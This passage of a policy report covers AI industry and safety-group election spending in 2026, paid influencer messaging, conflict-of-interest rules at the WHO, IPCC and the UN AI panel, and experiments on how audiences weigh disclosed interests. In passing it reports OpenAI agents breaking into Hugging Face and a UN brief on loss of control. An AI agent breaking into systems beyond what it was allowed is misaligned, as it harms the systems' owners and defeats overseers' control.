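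Meta has concentrated on state politics. Two of its committees, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, have names that don't mention the company. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* puts spending by Meta's groups at $1.9 million by 22 June. Two other Meta committees, American Tech Excellence with $45 million and META California with $20 million, were dormant. Even unspent money may have some effect, because state legislators voting on an AI bill know that Meta could spend it against them.

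### What the money told voters

Much of this spending did not pay for warnings. For the open-source investigators Bellingcat, Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an advertisement in Utah that praised a Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and one in Texas that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs also supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Both networks were apparently trying to gain allies in Congress, regardless of what voters thought the election was about.

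Some of the material did mention China. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a second advertisement for Gober, or a longer cut of the first, praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". A Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 showing it, and Gober won his party's nomination. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told the New York Post that the main consequence of "AI doomerism" would be America falling behind in the global AI race.

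Build American AI's message also reached professional video creators. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* describes a WIRED report by the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who found marketing agencies offering deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's technological rise as a threat. Lorenz learned of the campaign when one agency, SM4, pitched it to her. An SM4 staff member said the aim was to subtly shift the public debate by framing China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

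This is good evidence that someone made the offers, but it does not show which creators accepted or what they were paid. The safety side also pays creators. The American rules on labelling sponsored videos cover commercial advertising but not political messages, so a creator paid to warn about China may not have to tell viewers. Even if a label named Build American AI, viewers could not find out who funds it.

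*Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reports that in January 2026 more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act in suspiciously similar posts. The bill was meant to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which gave people worried about losing to China an obvious reason to support it and chip sellers an obvious reason to oppose it. The similar wording suggests that somebody supplied talking points, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone paid for the posts, and nothing in this episode involves Leading the Future.

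### The case against stricter rules

The argument about China is stronger than the slogans. If AI can find flaws in the software that banks and armies use, it matters which country has the best models. Both political networks treat Chinese AI as a threat. American rules don't bind Chinese companies, so if the United States slows down alone, it might give up its lead without making the world safer.

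How much a rule would reduce America's lead over China depends on whether it delays the release of models or slows the research behind them. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. A safety test that delays every new model by one month cuts the lead to five months and leaves it there. A rule that makes American research 10% slower shrinks the lead by about 1.2 months every year, so China catches up after five years. Someone who takes the Chinese threat very seriously could therefore accept the test and reject the second rule. An advertisement about defeating China doesn't help voters tell the two rules apart. It also contains no estimate to compare with the evidence, so it is hard to judge whether the advertisement inflates the threat.

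Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that the billionaires behind the industry groups say they are trying to keep the United States from losing to China. They may well mean it, and an investor can sincerely hold a belief that also protects his investments, as many donors to AI safety organisations do.

The industry's case for a single national law is mainly about cost. If complying with one state's AI law costs a company $100,000 a year, complying with fifty different ones could cost $5 million, which would burden a start-up far more than OpenAI. The danger is that Congress might replace strict state laws with a much weaker national one.

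The industry groups do not oppose every rule. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes an advertisement in which the super PAC's nonprofit arm asked lawmakers for standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. Public First also wants to protect children online, and Anthropic's own draft bill would have overridden some state laws. The two sides disagree most about how much power the states should keep.

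Like the oil industry's forecasts, these warnings leave out the harm a rule might prevent. A law that delays American AI companies by a month but stops one of their models from disabling a power grid could leave the country richer and better placed against China. Whether any particular law would do so is uncertain, but having no law will always look better in a forecast that includes only the delay.

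### Nine lines of attack on AI safety

In September 2026 the industry's supporters shifted from criticizing the cost of regulation to criticizing the people who asked for it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put the danger of extinction on front pages, and a wave of posts on X accused those who warned about AI of running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was behind the posts.

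Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the accusations. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. They included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate OpenAI's runaway agents, and arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, but they rose sharply right after Coxon resigned on 8 September. An essay by Amodei calling for the industry to pace its development may have added to the rise, especially in the attacks on METR.

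Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or organisations with a stake in the outcome. Johnston names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, the White House, and the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Johnston concludes that the critics are doing what they accuse AI safety groups of doing, but he accepts that those groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

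The timing of the hostile posts is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign than it looks. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, and any event that large will draw both praise and criticism. Hundreds of annoyed people reading the same news would produce a sudden rise in hostile posts, just as a campaign would. Comparing the critics with Coxon's supporters would help distinguish the two explanations. If both groups' posts rose at the same time and by the same proportion, the rise alone would not indicate coordination.

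Johnston's way of choosing accounts can show who posted the most criticism of AI safety groups, but not what share of all the critics had a financial interest. If 1,000 accounts criticised these groups, and the 40 with ties to the industry posted the most, a study of the 50 busiest accounts would find industry ties in 80% of them, although the share among all 1,000 would be 4%. Keyword searches also miss posts that use other words, and software can mistake a joke or a quotation for an attack.

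Some prominent critics had no known ties to the industry, including Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams, and a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss fears about AI safety as the industry's own hype. Critics who do work for the industry are at least as likely to have been funded because they already opposed regulation as to have been paid for particular posts. A venture capital firm that dislikes regulation has no need to bribe employees who already agree with it.

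Johnston has an interest of his own, since he runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, and his findings discredit people who attack groups like his. The Midas Project's funding deserves the same scrutiny he gives its opponents' funding. But his conclusion about the loudest accounts is fairly easy to check, because the posts and many of the affiliations are public.

### What both sides spent in 2026

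By early December the Leading the Future network had spent $37.6 million for or against candidates for Congress, by Citation Needed's count. On the safety side, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $18.5 million in spending by Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC that supports Democrats. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* lists $7.9 million for the Republican counterpart. The industry side spent about 40% more than these two combined. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which used filings up to 11 November, found a slightly smaller gap, with $36.0 million on the industry side and $26.8 million on the safety side.

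| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light rules, one national framework | Stronger safeguards |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |
| Largest known sources | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, $75 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit, barred from election use |
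| Hidden | Donors to Build American AI | Most other donors to Public First Action |

Other totals are higher because they cover more. Axios put the safety side's spending at $48 million in October, which may include other groups or advertising that didn't ask for votes. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political money, counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That figure covers both sides and includes money political groups had received but not necessarily spent. Transformer's tracker lists the safety groups' donors only up to 30 September.

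More than a third of the two networks' spending on candidates went to one primary. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had helped to write the state's AI safety law, ran for the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. The safety side spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what the industry spent attacking him, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reports that he pledged to pursue the same regulation. The industry had helped to defeat Bores without getting a friendlier candidate.

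Both networks then grew cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest late bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group spent $4.8 million supporting her. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the races that PaidForPolitics had recorded as called by mid-November, 69% of the industry side's money and 77% of the safety side's had backed the winner. These percentages are a poor measure of influence, because a group can raise its score by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

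The industry's donors were losing confidence before the election. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. On election day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Four weeks later Brockman and Altman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Brockman had helped pay for a campaign against strict rules before he asked for limits himself, though the two positions would be consistent if he prefers an agreement among companies to a law.

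## Expert panels and their rules on declaring interests

Governments that distrust advertisements from both the AI industry and its critics can ask a panel of scientists to assess the danger. People give such a panel's report more weight than a company's, so a member's undeclared interest can do more harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the IPCC tightened their rules on declaring interests around 2011, after critics embarrassed them. The United Nations' new panel on AI faces similar complaints.

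### The WHO and swine flu

On 11 June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of swine flu, a new strain of influenza. Some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect once the WHO declared a pandemic. Sales of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug that governments stockpiled, brought the Swiss company Roche 3.2 billion francs that year, more than five times as much as in 2008. The pandemic was milder than many experts had feared. Laboratory tests confirmed about 18,500 deaths, although researchers later estimated that the true number was between 150,000 and 575,000.

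In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the BMJ, a British medical journal, that some of the scientists behind the WHO's 2004 guidelines on pandemic drugs and vaccines had taken money from companies that made such products. Fred Hayden, who wrote the part on antiviral drugs, confirmed that Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. The guidelines advised countries to consider stockpiling antivirals and did not mention the payments. The scientists had declared their industry work in other publications, but the WHO would not tell the BMJ whether they had declared it to the organisation, or how the organisation had responded.

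The WHO had also kept secret the names of most of the emergency committee that advised its director-general, Margaret Chan, on declaring the pandemic. It said this protected the members from outside pressure. When it published their names and interests in August 2010, it disclosed that one had been a paid consultant to Roche and GlaxoSmithKline until 2007, and that two others worked at public laboratories that received research money from vaccine makers. A research contract pays for a laboratory's staff and equipment, so it doesn't give a scientist a personal stake as a consulting fee does, but she may still hesitate to offend a company that pays her colleagues' wages.

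A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. It criticised the WHO for not disclosing its advisers' interests promptly, and thought the secrecy had fed suspicion. The committee was not fully independent, because Chan had convened it and it was judging her decisions. But its main conclusion is plausible, because the WHO defined a pandemic by how widely a virus had spread, and anyone could check that swine flu had spread widely enough. The definition ignored severity, so it made a fairly mild disease sound more dangerous than it was.

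The WHO now names the members of its emergency committees, as it did for Covid-19 in 2020. Its advisers use a form to declare their investments, their paid work over the past four years and any related funding for their research units. Officials can then let an adviser take part fully, exclude her from part of the discussion, or exclude her altogether.

### The IPCC's confidential forms

The IPCC had no policy on conflicts of interest until 2011. In early 2010 it admitted that it had wrongly said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and it joined the UN Secretary-General in asking the InterAcademy Council, a body run by national science academies, to review its procedures. That August, the council reported that IPCC leaders, authors and staff did not have to disclose their interests, and it called for a rigorous policy covering all of them.

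Newspapers had already accused the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, of profiting from his advice to banks and energy companies. The accountancy firm KPMG found that the fees had gone to the nonprofit research institute he ran in Delhi, not to him. The institute had commissioned KPMG's review, but the Sunday Telegraph apologised for its article. Even so, his institute had received money from companies with an interest in climate policy, and the IPCC had no procedure for deciding whether that was a conflict of interest.

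The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, adopted in May 2011, covers interests that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. These interests include consulting work, shares and research money from companies. A strong opinion alone does not count as a conflict, and the IPCC tries to balance opinions by choosing authors with different views. Prospective authors submit a disclosure form to the leaders of their working group. A standing committee that includes legal experts from the IPCC's two parent agencies deals with senior officials and hard cases. Someone who can't resolve a conflict normally loses the role. The IPCC may keep a person whose contribution is unique, but it must explain the exception publicly.

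All other forms stay confidential. This may encourage people to be frank, but readers can't check whether the reviewers took an interest seriously. Jessica Weinkle complained to the US Senate that some IPCC authors also developed scenarios for central banks with philanthropic money. Published forms could help to settle complaints like this.

Publication would not solve everything. In the same month as it adopted its policy, the IPCC announced that renewable sources could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050. That figure came from one of the most optimistic of 164 scenarios. Sven Teske of Greenpeace had helped to write the scenario, and was a lead author of the chapter that discussed it. The report named his employer, so readers could have found the connection. A rule against assessing one's own work would have helped more than another disclosure. (Scientists from ExxonMobil have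 also contributed to IPCC reports, with their employer's name printed beside their own.)

### Forty experts on AI

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025 to review research on the technology's benefits and dangers. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members to three-year terms from more than 2,600 applicants. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained and said the Russian member's role at a state-owned bank raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

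The biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page show that other members also had commercial employers. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce each employ one member. At least five others have founded or run smaller technology firms, and most of the rest are academics. The members elected two co-chairs: Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, who leads the AI safety nonprofit LawZero.

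The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) directed the UN to support its scientific panel on AI from existing resources. It also invited voluntary contributions, including from companies, as long as the contributions were made public. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, acknowledges four donors but does not list how much each gave. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by the founder of eBay.

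### What the members must declare

Candidates had to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The duty covers a grant to a member's laboratory as well as shares in her own name.

Members also count as UN "experts on mission". The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) bar an expert from helping to manage a business, or holding a financial interest in one, if she or the business could benefit from her UN position. She must give up the financial interest or take no part in the matter. The Secretary-General decides whether a conflict exists, after consulting whoever appointed her. He may ask for a financial statement, which must remain confidential.

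These rules suit personal stakes better than institutional ones. Suppose a professor owns $50,000 of shares in an AI company, which has also given her laboratory a $2 million grant. If a favourable UN report raised the share price by 10%, she would gain $5,000. If a harsh one led the company to cancel the grant, several of her colleagues could lose their jobs. She can sell the shares in an afternoon, but to remove the conflict created by the grant, she would have to stand aside or find the laboratory another funder.

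Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the British government awarded LawZero up to £697,756 for a research project led by Bengio, under a programme whose advisory board he had joined. The money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio, and a minister told the House of Lords that the board plays no part in choosing grants. But the minister did not answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl adds that each institution checks only its own decision, so it may be nobody's job to consider how an expert's several roles affect one another. He thinks the UN did better, because it assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, such as members stepping aside from some work.

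The AI panel has to settle many of its other procedures itself. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed rules and adopted a vague resolution instead. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write rules that will also apply to them, whereas at the IPCC the member governments decide on the conflict-of-interest policy. Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which had wanted governments to have more say.

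### The criticism in Tech Policy Press

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), appeared in the online magazine Tech Policy Press two days after the panel was due to begin presenting its work in Geneva. They complained that the UN had named the donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had not published any member's declaration of interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They wanted the UN to publish full declarations, create a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pool donations so that no government could pay for a particular report.

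They also asked whose evidence the panel had used. In its preliminary report, the panel warns that AI companies carry out many safety assessments of their own products, yet it relies on evidence from those companies and groups close to them. One example is the finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over a year, the faster rate would mean an eightfold increase and the slower rate a little over threefold. A panel that can't run its own tests may have no better sources, but it could say how much it trusts each one.

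Tucker and colleagues also argued that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. This seems only partly fair, because the report's summary discusses child abuse images, damage to mental health and misleading content before it says that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their demand for an explanation of how the panel chose its priorities is still reasonable, since decisions about funding and panel membership can both favour one view without any dishonesty. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* went further and called warnings of existential risk free advertising for the industry.

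The critics declared interests too. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press published an article questioning the Omidyar Network, from which it has received grants, so the article is harder to explain as a favour to a donor.

### The September brief and Byline Times

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release, says the panel concluded that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. It adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The brief itself separated what had happened from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel released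 it unedited as world leaders gathered in New York, and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

Four days later, the British news outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The acknowledgement doesn't show that the brief was biased, but it makes it more important for readers to know who had which interests and whether anyone recused themselves.

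Public records show one such tie. LawZero's early donors included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, a past donor to OpenAI. The brief does not appear to have helped either company. It criticised an incident at OpenAI and blamed training methods common across the industry, including at Anthropic. Bengio has a more direct professional interest, because LawZero is trying to develop a safer kind of AI, and its work looks more valuable if current training methods are dangerous. However, he had these fears before LawZero existed.

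Other panel members have the opposite interests. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, employs one of them. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI and train agents themselves, so their employees had reason to welcome criticism of a rival but not of the whole industry. Readers can also compare the brief with OpenAI's own account of the attack. The company had little to gain from exaggerating its loss of control, so its disclosure supports the basic facts more strongly than agreement from another group with the same donors as LawZero.

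### Three systems compared

Tucker and colleagues rank international bodies by openness. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database. The WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, while the IPCC keeps its forms confidential.

| | WHO | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members declare | Investments, paid work and research-unit funding related to the subject | Relevant professional, financial and other interests | All financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality |
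| To whom | WHO staff | Working-group leaders or a standing committee | The UN, with the Secretary-General judging business and financial conflicts |
| Published? | Yes, relevant interests | No, except when the IPCC tolerates a conflict | No individual declarations by July 2026 |
| What follows from a conflict | Full, partial or no participation | The person resolves it or normally loses the role | The member gives up the financial interest or stands aside |

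The AI panel's duty to declare interests is as broad as either of the others, but the public can see less of what members declare than at the WHO. The UN could publish the declarations without changing who sits on the panel, though it would probably have to leave out some private details, such as the value of a member's savings. Experiments can help to show whether publication would make readers trust the panel more.

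The AI panel is better protected from governments than the IPCC, whose member states approve the summary of each report line by line. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings need no approval from the UN, and the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. But the office that coordinates the secretariat also raises money for it and has its own policy goals. Tucker and colleagues therefore want a clearer separation between that office and the panel's research.

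### The cost of excluding experts

The European Union has a stricter rule than the UN for the scientists who help enforce its AI Act. They may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one. If the UN had banned employees of AI companies, it would have lost about an eighth of its panel, including people who know how the companies train and test their models.

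Barring everyone with industry funding would exclude many more experts than barring company employees, since companies pay for much academic research on AI. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that companies have spent so heavily on universities and think tanks that the EU will be unable to manage the conflicts of interest on its panel. If so, barring only employees would leave many of those conflicts in place. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise, allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group.

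A rule that counts only company money can also bias a panel towards alarm. Suppose that of 100 qualified experts, AI companies fund 60, donors who fear a catastrophe fund 20, and 20 have neither kind of support. If the UN barred everyone with company money, donor-funded experts would rise from a fifth of the pool to half. Barring both groups would leave only 20 people, some of whom may know little about the newest models. The same test should therefore apply to grants from Google and from Coefficient Giving.

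Even a panel chosen this carefully would attract complaints. The council that reviewed the IPCC later merged into the InterAcademy Partnership, whose *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are. A panel loses less expertise by asking members to step aside from particular topics than by excluding them entirely. The Microsoft employee on the UN panel, for example, runs a laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and charities. He could help write about AI in African health care and leave the room when the panel discusses OpenAI, and a published record would let readers confirm that he had left.

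## Whether audiences discount a warning when they know who paid

If the United Nations published its AI panellists' declarations of interest, readers would still have to decide how far to trust the panel. An ideal listener would treat a warning as weaker evidence if its source stood to gain from it, but wouldn't dismiss it. Psychologists have tested how real listeners respond, mostly in experiments about paid advisers and scientists who work with companies. Recent experiments about AI have focused more on the message than on the speaker's interests.

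### Arguing against one's own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read a newspaper interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the courts should be weaker, which would have suited him. When he argued for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. People apparently thought he would not take that position unless he believed it.

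In a 1978 study by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, participants read a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech persuaded them more when they believed the politician had a business background, or had given the speech to the company's supporters, than when they believed he was an environmentalist talking to environmentalists.

A speaker's background may distort what he sees, and his audience may affect what he is willing to say. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) similarly distinguish seeming biased from seeming dishonest, and treat them as separate judgements, each with its own effect on persuasion. The people donors choose to fund may be biased but are not lying, so a listener who hears only that somebody paid them may suspect them of dishonesty rather than bias.

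The theory is harder to apply to AI companies, because people disagree about where the companies' interests lie. People who expect talk of extinction to bring regulation will think Anthropic is arguing against its own interest, while others will see the same talk as marketing. Even when people recognise a speaker's motive, they can overlook it if they already agree with him, according to research by Tito Grillo and Cristiane Pizzutti described in PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective*. News about who funds a warning may therefore mainly influence people who already doubted it.

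### Jars of coins and houses in Pittsburgh

The best-known experiment on disclosing a conflict of interest used jars of coins. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse and that listeners don't discount the advice enough. According to Cain's thesis of the same title, the 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon University students, each assigned one of two roles. Guessers saw each of six jars from about three feet away for ten seconds and estimated its value, earning up to $5 for an accurate answer. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and sent a guesser a written suggestion.

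In one group, advisers earned more when the guesser was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guesser's answer was too high, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. The experimenters disclosed this conflict of interest to only one of these two groups, in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
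| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Guessers seemed to discount the advice more heavily, but their answers were still $1.33 higher. Neither of these changes in the guessers' behaviour was statistically significant, but the increase in their errors was.

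The average jar held $18.16, so guessers who knew about the conflict were almost exactly right on average. Their individual errors were larger than those of guessers who didn't know, because their answers varied more. Two people who guess $8 and $28, for example, average $18, but each is off by about $10. Advisers and guessers both tended to underestimate the jars, so an adviser who exaggerated could accidentally help a guesser. The fall in guessers' earnings was also just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

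*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) addressed some of these weaknesses with a larger experiment, which the thesis also describes. Its 261 participants estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers knew what similar houses nearby had sold for. Those with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict in their own handwriting suggested $255,000. This time guessers discounted the advice significantly when they knew about the conflict, but they still earned less than guessers who did not know, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011).

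Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect listeners to discount what they hear. In a follow-up experiment, many of those who changed their advice did exaggerate more, but a smaller group became more restrained, apparently because they feared that obvious exaggeration would backfire. There was stronger evidence that disclosure eases the conscience, as participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had received a disclosure.

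A company or campaign group that names its funders might likewise feel free to tell only its own side. But the advisers in these experiments were anonymous students, while organisations that warn the public have reputations to protect and critics who check their claims.

### Following advice without trusting it

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the American population, then 281 million, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from somebody who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Those students' answers still leaned towards the suggestion, and knowing this made no significant difference. McAfee's trillion-dollar figure for cybercrime could similarly influence a reader who knows what the company sells.

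Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Loewenstein and his co-authors describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice. The prizes on die A were worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisers would get a roll only if the other person chose die B. When these advisers recommended B, 52% of people followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. The people who were told trusted the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable rejecting it because that might imply that the adviser was corrupt.

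The pressure was weaker when people could choose in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict from a third party. All three conditions apply to someone reading a newspaper at home, so the effect probably matters little for public warnings. It may matter more for a minister meeting the head of an AI company in person.

### The case for disclosure

Other experiments found that disclosure helped. Disclosure reduced bias when Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt gave listeners feedback over many rounds and let advisers build reputations. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang got a similar result when listeners could punish bad advice.

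Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt told advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it had to be a lie, and the feedback often exposed the liar before the next round. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a liar was always penalised if the listener asked for it. A doctor who favours a sponsor's drug, by contrast, usually believes that it works, and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

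Cain was defending his own earlier results, although the article declares no conflicts of interest. His objection is still sound, and it applies especially well to warnings of catastrophe, because nobody can compare a forecast of extinction with the true value at the end of each round.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also use coin jars, but their advisers have reputations to protect. They warn that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and argue that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The argument about competition depends on clients wanting accurate advice. The hurricane modeller RMS had competitors, but some of its customers may have preferred high estimates.

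### Scientists with partners and opinions

People already have opinions about scientists and food companies, whereas students guessing the value of coins have none about their advisers. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told participants about research on the possible health risks of genetically modified food or trans fats, varying whether the researchers came from a university, a government agency, a campaign group, a food company, or some combination of these. When the company was involved, 77% of participants had something negative to say about the partnership, compared with 28% when it was not. Adding a more trusted partner did not remove the suspicion.

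The participants judged a list of partners and had no results to check. The experiment therefore shows that people react strongly to a company's name, but not whether they discount its research by the right amount. It also doesn't show how people would react if a company paid for research that caused alarm, because a food company would normally gain from reassuring results.

Scientists seem to lose much less trust by taking a political position than by taking a company's money. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. In different versions, he reported a finding, described a risk, discussed the pros and cons of several policies, called for strong action, or supported a specific policy. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six statements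 did not harm his credibility or that of his colleagues. The exception was a call for more nuclear power stations. Kotcher told Eos, in *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy study suggests*, that scientists' professional culture discourages anything resembling advocacy.

Kotcher's university centre specialises in communicating about climate change, so the result was convenient for it. The experiment also measured only the response to a single post. A scientist who campaigned for years or took money from a campaign group might lose more trust.

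Anna Rabinovich and colleagues found in 2012 that people responded better to a message about the climate when its style matched what they thought scientists were trying to do. A persuasive message did worse with people who expected scientists to inform them than with people who expected persuasion. Speakers who admit they want to persuade may therefore put people off less than speakers who claim to be neutral and then argue for one side.

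### Frightening messages

A frightening message can fail even when people don't question the speaker's motives. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended either with a catastrophe or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after reading the catastrophic version. A second experiment, in which 45 people watched videos, gave a similar result. Feinberg and Willer concluded that people rejected the warning because the thought of innocent people suffering conflicted with their belief in a just world.

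These samples were small for such a widely quoted idea. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team published a related but much bigger test of 11 approaches to climate communication, with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Messages of doom increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12 percentage points, more than any other approach. But they reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Alarming messages may therefore spread well online without leading people to do much about climate change.

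Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction from AI have not produced lasting public action, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages and report that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Some of the team work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and Blue State, an agency that advises campaigns, so they have an interest in selling a new strategy. If they are right, a group that only wanted to worry as many people as possible would talk about jobs instead of extinction.

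### Two studies of warnings about AI

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups each read a different short text about AI and the environment, which was either encouraging or alarming and cited either a scientist's work or a news article. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

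People who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The encouraging texts raised the rating by 20.5 points and the alarming ones lowered it by 29.4. The messenger hardly mattered, as the alarming text lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited the news. Of the study's many outcomes, the messenger significantly affected only people's interest in AI-enabled fridges, and that effect could easily be chance.

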